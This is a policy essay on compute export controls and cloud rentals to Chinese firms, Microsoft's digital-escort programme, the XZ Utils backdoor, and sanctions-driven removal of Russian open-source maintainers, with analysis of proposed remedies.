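Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for a reportable training run. Suppose a foreign customer rents 10,000 accelerators, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. That is about what an H200 achieves in practice, since chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Together they do 4×10^18 operations a second, so the run takes

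10^26 ÷ (4×10^18) = 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

A provider that hosted the whole job would almost certainly notice it, because the contract would be worth about $170 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour. But the customer could split the job among three providers, using them all at once or one after another.

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Time at each provider | Operations each provider hosts |
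|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10,000 | 290 days | 10^26 |
| Three at once | about 3,300 | 290 days | about 3.3×10^25 |
| Three in turn | 10,000 | about 97 days | about 3.3×10^25 |

Using three providers at once is much harder than using them in turn, because chips training the same model must keep exchanging results, and connections between companies' data centres are far slower than those inside one. Engineers can reduce the traffic, but this makes training somewhat less efficient. To use the providers in turn, the customer saves the partly trained model as a file, copies it to the next provider and continues training. Each provider sees a customer that uploads a very large file, rents 10,000 chips for three months and then downloads another large file.

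If a customer splits a job at the reporting threshold equally among three cloud providers, each hosts a third of the threshold amount and none has to report. The Commerce Department could add up the thirds only if it received reports on smaller jobs and knew that the three accounts belonged to the same customer. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover each third, but the customer could then split the job among more providers, and the department would receive reports on many more ordinary companies.

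The interim definition had another gap, because it covered only models trained on a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. The 10,000 chips in this example have a theoretical maximum of about 10^19 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the run would not have been reported even at a single provider. The department could have closed this gap in a final rule, but it would still have had to choose between a threshold that customers could avoid and one that covered a great many of them.

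### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this interpretation, an export occurs when a chip or a piece of code crosses a border, and a remote user who cannot download the provider's software receives neither. The distinction was reasonable in 2009, but after October 2022 it meant that a Chinese company barred from importing advanced chips could still legally rent ten thousand of them through the cloud.

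Congress has been working on a remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would amend the 2018 export-control statute to let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. It would not itself forbid any rental. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the new power would depend on a finding that the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

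Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to McCormick's office in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to prioritise the bill. By mid-November only the House had passed it.

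One dispute is over what counts as a cloud service. The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The definition matters because a provider can sell the same computing power as bare servers or as a managed service that trains the model for the customer. If the law covered only one, providers would have a reason to sell the other.

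A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that adversaries should not be able to dodge export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy." Voluntary reporting might help a company that already suspects a customer, but it gives companies no reason to look more closely at customers who pay well.

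### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to regulate rentals of computing power by placing a condition on the export of chips rather than on the rental service. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those places. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the chips.

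A data centre that takes on such a customer after delivery also needs a licence. One that was already serving such customers must get a licence by about 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions. Exporters and data centres must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. The government has thus introduced a know-your-customer duty after all, but through export law and for data centres abroad.

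The rule treats computing power as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the government also uses in licensing H200 sales. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. The customer in the example above would have 10,000, about thirteen times the limit. If it split them among three providers, it would still have more than four times the limit at each, and it would need at least fourteen providers to stay below. Using the providers one after another would not help, because the limit applies to the computing power a customer has at a given moment rather than the total work it does, which makes it a much better test than the one in Biden's order. A single operator also cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because data centres that are networked to work as a unit count together, as Morrison Foerster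 explain.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, will be harder to police. The bureau argues that recommending videos does not pose the same threat as training an advanced general-purpose model. But a large Chinese internet company may do both on the same chips. To know whether a licence is needed, the data centre has to find out what its customer is running, which is much more intrusive than finding out who the customer is.

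The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. Moving a chip from a Californian warehouse to Virginia is not an export, so a condition on exports does not cover it. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia might therefore look for some in Virginia, although the American government could at least subpoena the provider there. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap, which is the best remaining argument for passing it. It would also strengthen the bureau's legal position, since Morrison Foerster call some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of past rentals "significant but contestable".

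Representative Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale" to its main enemy. He overstated what the rule does, because the bureau will consider applications to rent chips to Chinese companies case by case and may approve them.

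Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Diverting the chips would have been illegal all along, while renting them out was mostly legal until November 2026. Inspectors can check for diversion by counting the servers in a building, but they can't determine who is logged in that way.

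### Privacy, cost and evasion

The 2024 proposal is about foreign customers, but it would also burden domestic ones, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. An American who rents a five-dollar server for a personal website might have to prove they are American. A record linking a real name to a server could endanger a dissident or journalist abroad if someone stole it or a court ordered the provider to hand it over.

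The 2021 order requires limits on who may see the records, but the department's replies on privacy are thin. Several of the 21 comments the department received that year asked it to respect European and Californian privacy law. The department answered that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by exemptions. That may settle whether collecting the information is lawful, but not whether it is worthwhile. Many commenters, however, encouraged the department to help American police regain access to records of who owns internet domains, which had become harder to get since the European law took effect.

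Most commenters expected substantial costs and asked the department to weigh them against the security benefit. The department accepted that at least some providers would face compliance costs, and pointed to the exemptions and the flexibility for smaller firms. Those concessions matter because much of the cost of an identity system is the same however many customers use it. Amazon could absorb that cost fairly easily, but a small hosting company might stop taking foreign customers.

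Some companies also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. This is more likely for customers who want a single server, whether for a shop or a phishing campaign, because they can rent one in dozens of countries. Customers who want 10,000 advanced chips will mostly find American designs wherever they look, so a rule attached to the chips can still apply when they use a foreign provider. Such a rule can still be expensive, as the $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled after the November rule suggests.

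Some commenters predicted that identity checks would fail because capable hackers know how to avoid them. This is probably right about small accounts, which can be opened with a stolen passport or the help of a willing friend. AI companies have the same trouble with the proxy accounts that rivals use for distillation. A shell company in Singapore with a local director and a real bank account could pass a more careful check. But it is hard to spend $170 million anonymously. A provider negotiates a contract of that size in person, checks whether the customer can pay and reserves part of a building for it. Asking who ultimately owns the customer adds little to that work, and prosecutors could charge a customer who lies.

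Identity checks are therefore more useful for the few customers who rent the most computing power than for the millions who rent a little. The training report was the part of the 2024 proposal that concentrated on large customers, but it lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order. The surviving part would check everyone. If the department returns to the proposal, it would do better to require ownership checks on every customer above a capacity threshold, American or foreign, and exempt the rest. That rule would be conduct-based, and it would also catch a foreign company that rented through an American front.

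### Microsoft's digital escorts

A cloud provider's engineers pose a different problem, because the provider knows who they are and has decided to trust them. In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations.

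Department rules required the people handling such data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft, whose engineers work all over the world, met the requirement by putting an American in the middle. As ProPublica described it, a typical job went as follows:

1. An engineer in China opened an online ticket for a task, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug.
2. An American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, picked up the ticket and met the engineer in a video call.
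3. The engineer sent the escort the commands to run.
4. The escort entered them into the Defense Department's system.

The engineer never logged in to the system, so formally no foreigner had access to it. But the engineer decided what happened there, and many escorts were poorly placed to object. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned little more than the minimum wage. One staffing contractor supplied about fifty escorts, who handled hundreds of requests from China each month. An escort told ProPublica that "we really can't tell" whether the engineers were doing anything malicious.

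Suppose an engineer sends a 300-line script to repair a faulty logging service. The script fixes the fault, but one line also creates an extra user account. The escort sees that the fault is gone and closes the ticket. To notice the extra line, the escort would have to read and understand the script and know which accounts should exist. Someone who could do that could probably have fixed the fault without help. The escort's clearance is some evidence of loyalty, but the job also requires technical skill.

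Microsoft replied that it trained its escorts, kept logs, had an internal process for reviewing requests and had followed the government's requirements. It seems to have met those requirements, at least formally. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft, in a security plan it gave the department in early 2025, mentioned escorts for people without the necessary screening but did not disclose that any of those people were in China. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, had not known about the arrangement and told ProPublica, "I probably should have known about this."

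ProPublica did not identify any case in which an engineer in China had used the arrangement to spy or do damage. This offers limited reassurance, because the escorts were best placed to notice a harmful command and said they could not. Chinese hackers have broken into Microsoft's cloud without such help. In 2023 they used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior American officials, and investigators did not trace the theft to the escort programme. The case for ending the arrangement rested on what an engineer could have done, much like the case against the cryptocurrency mine near the missile base in Wyoming.

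The case was still strong. Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to help the state's intelligence services, and the police could act against an engineer in China who refused. The danger therefore existed even if the engineers were loyal to Microsoft. Microsoft could also fix the problem at a modest cost by giving the work to people outside China.

Within days of the report, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. It later promised similar steps for other federal customers, after ProPublica reported that foreign engineers, including some in China, had also worked on cloud systems for civilian agencies. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, demanded an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers and ordered a separate investigation into whether the engineers had done any harm. In September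 the department barred its vendors from using personnel in China on its systems. It also required more detailed logs of other foreign engineers' work and technically qualified supervisors for them. Congress put a ban into the annual defence law that President Trump signed in December 2025. ProPublica described it as covering anyone based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

A ban based on where engineers work is easier to defend than one based on their nationality. A Chinese citizen at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle may have relatives whom the Chinese government could threaten, but is not personally within its reach, and Microsoft can observe that engineer's work more closely. Hegseth blurred this distinction when he promised to end the use of Chinese nationals. The difference has little practical effect for systems that only U.S. citizens and permanent residents may access, but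 it would matter a great deal if other employers modeled their policies on his announcement.

The requirements for better logs and qualified supervisors are less publicised than the ban but may do more for security. The ban removes the engineers whom Beijing could most easily compel, but the Pentagon still lets engineers from other countries work under escort, and a criminal or a spy could bribe one of those engineers or steal their login. An escort who cannot read a script will not notice that it creates an extra account, whatever the nationality of the engineer who wrote it.

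## The XZ Utils backdoor

Microsoft knew who its engineers in China were, but an open-source project may know a contributor only by a username and an email address, and judge them by the code they send. Between 2021 and 2024, someone exploited this to plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on almost every Linux server. Whoever did it spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, which makes this the strongest case for treating contributors as possible agents.

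### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

In the 2000s, Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed the xz file format with some help, and he kept maintaining the software without pay. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless patch (a proposed change to the code), followed by many useful ones.

In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was slow to accept Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. The next month a second account, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work.

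These people do not seem to have existed anywhere else. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) describes email accounts whose encryption keys were created on the day of the user's first post or a few days before. Users can generate new keys for old accounts, so this doesn't prove that the accounts were new. But the most natural reading is that whoever controlled Tan also controlled Tan's supporters.

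By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code without Collin's approval, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time. Tan made 304 changes that year and Collin made 172, according to sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet*. Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service and later took control of the project's web page.

### How the backdoor worked and how far it spread

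The attack relied on a gap between the code that people review and the code that they install. It went roughly as follows:

1. On 23 February 2024 Tan added hidden code to the repository, the public store of the project's source code. It was inside test files, which developers use to check that a program copes with unusual or damaged input.
2. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, a bundle of files from which others build the program. The archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository.
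3. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which package thousands of programs into an operating system, built xz from the archive. The script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into xz's library.
4. On several distributions, the server program that handles remote logins loads that library indirectly. The hidden code took over part of the login check, so that the attacker could run commands on the machine without logging in.

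Reviewers had little chance of seeing this. Nobody can read a compressed test file, and according to a note written long before Tan arrived, many of these files had no better source code than the files themselves. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), points out that the hidden files are harmless without the trigger, which was never in the repository. Release archives usually include some extra generated files, so one more script did not look odd. Tan was also one of the two reviewers by then.

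On 4 March Red Hat's testing tools began reporting memory errors in the new version. Tan published a decoy fix, altered the hidden code and released version 5.6.1. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, then noticed that logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. On 29 March he posted *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), which reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

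The altered versions had reached Debian's "unstable" and "testing" branches, Fedora's development branch and the beta of Fedora 40, but not the stable systems that most servers run. They could soon have reached stable releases, because Fedora 40 and a new long-term version of Ubuntu were both due in April, and Tan had asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1 the day before Freund's post. On 5 March, however, the developers of systemd, the component that linked the login program to xz, had merged a change that removed the link. They made the change to trim unnecessary dependencies, but Cox thinks it would have defeated the backdoor once distributions adopted it.

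### What is known about Jia Tan

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many people suspect a state, because the operation took years of skilled work and brought in no money along the way. The security researcher known as the Grugq suspected Russia's foreign-intelligence service. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that there was no indication yet whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible.

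The physical evidence is mostly time stamps. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), the Linux developer Alejandro Colomar counted 676 changes dated eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which fits China but also Singapore and Western Australia. Another fourteen were two or three hours ahead, which fits eastern Europe. Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger had already argued that Tan was faking an Asian time zone. Two days after the count, Colomar traced some of the odd dates to changes that Collin had written in Finland and Tan had re-applied. He called the dates "a red herring" and concluded that Tan had been on Asian time throughout, though this does not obviously account for the ten dates that were three hours ahead. The evidence is weak either way, because anyone can set a computer to any time zone.

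The Nightly, an Australian news site, reported that a Chinese citizen had boasted of the attack in an online chat, and said it had evidence that he was a senior official's son. But people sometimes boast online about things they haven't done, and sheets.works wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet identified Tan. A state seems to me the most likely culprit, but there is no good public evidence that points to China or Russia over anyone else.

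### Nationality and identity checks

A nationality check would not have stopped the attack, because Collin knew only what Tan chose to reveal about Tan's identity. If xz had refused Chinese contributors, the attacker could have picked a Canadian name and set their computer's clock to a Canadian time zone, while honest Chinese volunteers who used their own names would have had to leave. Senator Tom Cotton's proposal that the American government track contributors from hostile countries has the same weakness, which is also a reason to doubt that Linux's removal of Russian maintainers in 2024 gave much protection against spies.

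Identity verification might have stopped a criminal group, but probably not a state, which can issue a real passport to an invented person. It also doesn't protect against a genuine maintainer who later takes a bribe or loses a password. Still, even a video call would have given Tan a reason to back out and given investigators a face to identify.

The drawbacks of vetting contributors depend on whom a project checks. Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, told Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, that refusing anonymous contributions was the sort of well-meant change that could destroy open source as we know it. Dark Reading's *Spies Among Us* notes that developers have little reason to put up with certification for work they often do for free. CyberScoop's *Zero trust* adds that small projects have no IT department to run the checks.

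These objections are good ones against checking every contributor, but they are much weaker against checking the few people who can publish releases of very widely used software. Such a rule would be based on conduct, and a foundation could check people for many small projects at once. European law already gives such bodies some security duties as "open-source software stewards".

### More reviewers and reproducible builds

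Requiring two people to approve every change would probably not have helped here, because the second person would have been Collin, who could not have read the test files either. He had already approved a change from "Hans Jansen", another account with no presence outside the project. That change sped up one function and later gave the backdoor a place to attach itself. An outside reviewer might have asked why version 5.6.0 contained test files that no test used, as Freund did afterwards, but only if the reviewer was suspicious and had time to spare.

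Reproducible builds are more promising, but they would not have been enough by themselves. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program, so a tampered copy stands out. If Debian had built xz twice from Tan's archive, it would have produced the same backdoor twice. The distributions also needed to build from the public repository or check that the archive matched it. Arch Linux switched xz to building from the repository on 28 March, the day Freund privately warned the distributions. If Debian and Fedora had done so in February, their builds would have lacked the trigger and the hidden code would have done nothing.

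This is the only one of the four remedies that would clearly have stopped the attack as Tan carried it out. Tan could have responded by putting the trigger in the repository, but more people look there, and the repository keeps a permanent record of who added it. The remedy also doesn't require knowing who Tan is.

### Paying maintainers, and how many there are

Ferreira's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) claimed that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two people. The figure seems to come from sheets.works, which downloaded the history of 23 projects and counted the people who had made at least ten changes to each in the year to October 2026. Eleven projects had only one or two such people, including xz, which Collin again maintains alone.

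Eleven of 23 is 48 percent, but someone chose those 23 projects, so the share doesn't apply to all critical software. The threshold also misses people who review changes without writing many. *Open Source is one person* quotes a broader count from August 2025, in which about half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code, had a single maintainer. That is better evidence that the problem is common. The problem can also become acute quickly. In December 2025 libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, briefly lost its only maintainer, as Posch (2025) describes in *Libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained*.

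In a 2024 Tidelift survey of 437 open-source maintainers, summarised by Socket (2024), 60 percent were unpaid, and 61 percent of the unpaid ones worked alone. Funding tends to arrive after a disaster. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, received about $2,000 a year in donations until the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, and within two months the Linux Foundation had raised $5.4 million, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026). The sheets.works analysis found no new funding for xz after the backdoor. It may have missed some, because Collin opened a donation account in January 2025 on Liberapay, which is not among the four funding sources that Linux Stans lists.

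Some evidence suggests that funding improves security. *O$$ Security* (2024), by the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab, looked for six kinds of funding among the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages and the 1,000 most downloaded JavaScript packages, then compared the results with an automated score for security practices. Funded projects tended to score better, but the correlation was moderate and the data came from a single point in time, so perhaps well-run projects attract donors. The score also measures security practices rather than break-ins, and Tan, a diligent maintainer, would probably have raised xz's score.

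Funding tied to specific work has more visible results. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that the company funded and trained maintainers from 71 projects, who fixed over 1,100 flaws. GitHub assessed its own programme and had no comparison group.

A salary for Collin might have stopped Tan, since the pressure campaign worked on a man who was tired, unwell and maintaining the project as a hobby. But a salary does not supply a second person, and if Collin had received enough money to hire help in 2022, the obvious candidate would have been Tan. Sudo, which controls administrator rights on Linux and Mac computers, is the best-funded one-person project in the sheets.works count, with a budget of about $61,700 a year. The External Secrets Operator project had corporate sponsors but still lost most of its maintainers to burnout, according to SoftwareSeni's *Why the open source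 maintainer crisis became a boardroom emergency*.

### AI and the supply of trust

AI has since made it much faster to find flaws in open-source code. In October 2026 PHP, the language used by nearly 70 percent of websites, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) uses the episode to argue for funding. The fixes still have to reach users, and according to *Ceux qui font tenir l’internet* (Guillaud, 2026), millions of administrators can update PHP quickly thanks to tools maintained by one Czech volunteer, Ondřej Surý. Models could also help catch backdoors like Jia Tan's by comparing a release archive with its repository and explaining every difference, which is tedious for a person but easy to automate.

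The same models also produce many patches that people have to review. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 code repositories behind heavily used packages. The share of changes with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. The true share must be higher, since many people don't declare it. The count also leaves out patches that maintainers read and rejected, which add to the review time that concerns Zorz in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). In response, Rust, Godot and curl have tightened their rules on contributions, and ESLint has ended its programme for paying contributors, as Gooding (2026) reports in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*.

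AI agents also make helpful patches weaker evidence of good faith. Tan earned control of xz through two years of competent work, an effort that an attacker could make for only a few projects. By 2026 a small team could have AI agents write useful patches for dozens of projects at once, under dozens of names, along with the impatient emails. Maintainers will find it harder to tell such contributors from real ones, so they have more reason to build releases from public code that anyone can check.

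## Removing and tracking Russian and Chinese open-source contributors

Projects and governments can easily apply identity-based rules to most open-source developers in Russia and China, because they have no reason to hide and many list their employer. Such rules are harder to apply to someone like whoever controlled Jia Tan, who used an invented name. In October 2024, Linux removed about a dozen Russian maintainers because of American sanctions, and in December 2025 a senator asked the White House to track contributions from adversary nations.

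### The Linux removals

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has thousands of contributors, and a public file called MAINTAINERS lists who is responsible for each part. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the kernel's stable versions, announced that he had deleted the entries of 11 Russian programmers, according to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said the programmers could return if they provided sufficient documentation, but did not say what they had to document.

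Several of the 11 maintained drivers, the code that lets Linux operate a particular piece of hardware, such as an Acer laptop or the Russian Baikal-T1 chip. Kroah-Hartman seems to have selected people by email address. In *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed*, kirr (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, searched the old file for addresses ending in .ru and concluded that everyone with such an address had been removed.

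On 23 October Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed that sanctions were the reason. He dismissed critics as trolls and added, as It's FOSS reported, "I'm Finnish. Did you think I'd be *supporting* Russian aggression?" The next day Serge Semin, one of the 11, complained in a farewell message that a senior maintainer had refused to tell him what the requirements were.

Semin finally got an explanation from another maintainer, James Bottomley (2024), who apologised for how the project had handled the matter. Lawyers had advised that nobody could be a listed maintainer if their employer was under certain American sanctions or was owned or controlled by a sanctioned company. Semin's employer was on the sanctions list. Bottomley thanked him for his work and offered him an entry in the kernel's credits file.

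heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* took this to mean that all the removed maintainers worked for sanctioned companies or their subsidiaries. But Bottomley had confirmed it only for Semin. By 6 November the kernel had reinstated another of them, Abylay Ospan, according to a comment on LWN (2024). At least one removal was therefore unnecessary, and the lawyers could have written to 11 people before anyone deleted their names.

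The announcement itself also did damage. A Russian user, NotYourFox (2024), told Bottomley that his explanation might have settled the matter if Torvalds had not already replied, and that Torvalds's message had lost him most of the respect he had earned in Russia. Alexander Pevzner (2024), a developer in Moscow whose code helps Linux users print and scan, introduced himself to the mailing list as probably one of the "Russian trolls". Both objected less to the law than to Torvalds treating a question about compliance as support for a war.

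The removals are poor evidence about security because the project was not trying to improve it. If Kroah-Hartman had suspected the 11 people removed of planting malicious code, the obvious step would have been to re-examine their existing code. The project kept all of that code, and Bottomley hoped the Treasury would not make the project remove it.

### What American sanctions forbid

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "specially designated nationals", the people and companies with whom Americans may not do business. The ban also covers any company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent. Liability is strict, so Americans can be held liable even for accidental violations. Most export controls exempt technology that is already public, but sanctions have no such general exemption.

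They do usually exempt "informational materials", which appear to include source code. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel, advised developers in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) to draw the line roughly as follows.

| What happens | Linux Foundation's view |
|---|---|
| An engineer at a sanctioned company sends an unrequested fix for a memory bug | Generally allowed |
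| An American maintainer improves the fix and applies it | Generally allowed |
| The maintainer writes back to discuss the fix or ask for changes | Probably forbidden |
| The engineer sends a driver for the company's own processor | Probably forbidden |
| The project asks the engineer to sign a contributor licence agreement | Forbidden |

The third row explains why the Russians could not stay on the list. A maintainer spends much of the day discussing other people's changes, and an American who helps a sanctioned company's engineer improve a patch may be providing the company with a service. This is an odd result for security, since the project is allowed to accept the engineer's code but not to question the engineer about it.

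Rick Sanders, a lawyer writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, thinks the removals were defensible but unnecessary. Much of the speculation about their legal basis had centred on Executive Order 14071, which the US government had recently extended to software development. Sanders (2024), in *Linux banned Russian contributors*, points out that this order restricts services that Americans provide to Russians, not those that Russians provide to Americans by contributing to Linux. He doubts that any sanctions on Russia forbid such contributions, and cannot see how rejecting good code would weaken Russia's war effort.

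Both sides agree that Americans may receive the code. They disagree about whether an American who reviews it is providing a service, and OFAC had issued no clear guidance on this when the Foundation published its advice in January 2025. For a volunteer project with no lawyer, the practical answer may be to do nothing. Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries* quotes Heather Meeker, a specialist in open-source licences, as saying that smaller companies usually ignore such rules because they lack the resources to analyse them.

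Sanctions lists are also a poor guide to software risk. After James Bottomley's explanation, another developer noticed that Huawei appeared in the Treasury's search tool under a separate programme for companies linked to the Chinese military. Bottomley replied that his rule of thumb, until the lawyers told him otherwise, was "not on the SDN list, not a problem". By that test, Huawei's engineers could continue as maintainers, even though federal agencies may not buy Huawei's equipment. Ospan, however, had to leave until someone had checked his case.

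### Two packages from Russian companies

In 2025 Hunted Labs, an American security firm, warned about two widely used packages with Russian maintainers. One was easyjson, which programs written in Go use to convert data to and from JSON, a common text format. Developers at VK, a Russian internet company, control it. Privacy Guides' *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can't Live Without* quotes Hunted Labs as saying that state-owned entities control VK and that one of VK's leaders was under sanctions. In the same article, the firm compares a hidden flaw in the package to a "sleeper cell". The US Defense Department and many finance and health care companies used easyjson.

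The other was fast-glob, which finds files whose names match a pattern. Its only maintainer is Denis Malinochkin, who works for the Russian technology company Yandex. Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) reports that developers downloaded fast-glob about 70 million times a week and that at least 30 ready-made software packages at the Defense Department included it. The department had approved it for its repository of vetted software.

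Nobody has reported malicious code in either. *easyjson and foreign influence should we panic* (2025), by Anchore, another security company, found no evidence that using them creates a risk. A GitHub user reported an automatic warning that a program compiling easyjson had opened a file of stored passwords. The user thought this might be a false alarm, and it probably was, because the Go compiler does not run a package's code while compiling it.

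Users had worried about easyjson before Hunted Labs did, though for legal reasons. Someone asked the developers of Kubernetes, which manages programs across large groups of servers, to replace the package because of the sanctions on its owners. In Kubernetes' *Use of a third party library maintained by a Sanctioned Entity*, they declined. The foundation that hosts the project had advised that there was no problem, and removing the package would have meant persuading several other projects to drop it first. They also described how they handle every outside package, wherever it comes from:

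1. They record the exact version they use, so a new release does not reach them automatically.
2. They keep their own copy of its source code and build from that.
3. When someone proposes an update, they review what has changed.

If the Russian government forced VK to publish a harmful version of easyjson, that version would not affect Kubernetes unless one of the project's own reviewers approved the change. A reviewer can miss a subtle flaw, but these precautions also work against an attacker whose nationality is unknown.

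The library that had brought easyjson into Kubernetes later made it optional. Many popular JavaScript tools have moved from fast-glob to a newer package called tinyglobby. superchupu's *tinyglobby* describes the change as a way to modernise and improve performance, so the warning about Russia may have had little to do with it. According to DepScope's *tinyglobby*, the replacement has 145 million weekly downloads and one maintainer, so the tools that switched rely less on a developer in Russia but still depend on a single person.

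In August 2026 someone published a look-alike of fast-glob called fast-glob-fast. It tampered with the file that controls which keys can log in to the victim's computer, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-14177* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. This is the only documented attack that involves fast-glob's name, and as far as anyone knows, neither Malinochkin nor Yandex was behind it.

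### Senator Cotton's letter

On 17 December 2025 Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinated cybersecurity policy across the government. Cotton (2025) asked him to build up the government's ability to "maintain awareness of provenance and foreign influence" on open-source software and to "track contributions from developers in adversary nations", but did not ask for a ban.

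Cotton's evidence is the XZ backdoor, fast-glob, and a ranking that puts Alibaba and Huawei among the world's top 20 contributors to open-source software. None of these shows a developer known to be in Russia or China planting malicious code. Nobody knows where Jia Tan, who planted the XZ backdoor, was located, and nobody has found anything wrong with fast-glob. The ranking measures how much code the two companies write, and large companies everywhere contribute to software that their own products depend on.

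Cotton also quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised not to buy software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence". He leaves out the next words, "that presents risk to mission accomplishment", which require an official to judge how dangerous a product is. Without that condition, a Russian maintainer might be enough to rule a product out.

The argument from Chinese law is stronger. Cotton writes that China's national-security laws can compel companies to give the Communist Party technical assistance, and cites the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. That law requires network operators to help the police and state-security agencies protect national security and investigate crimes. It does not mention hidden code in foreign software, but a Chinese company ordered to insert some would have little chance of contesting the order in court.

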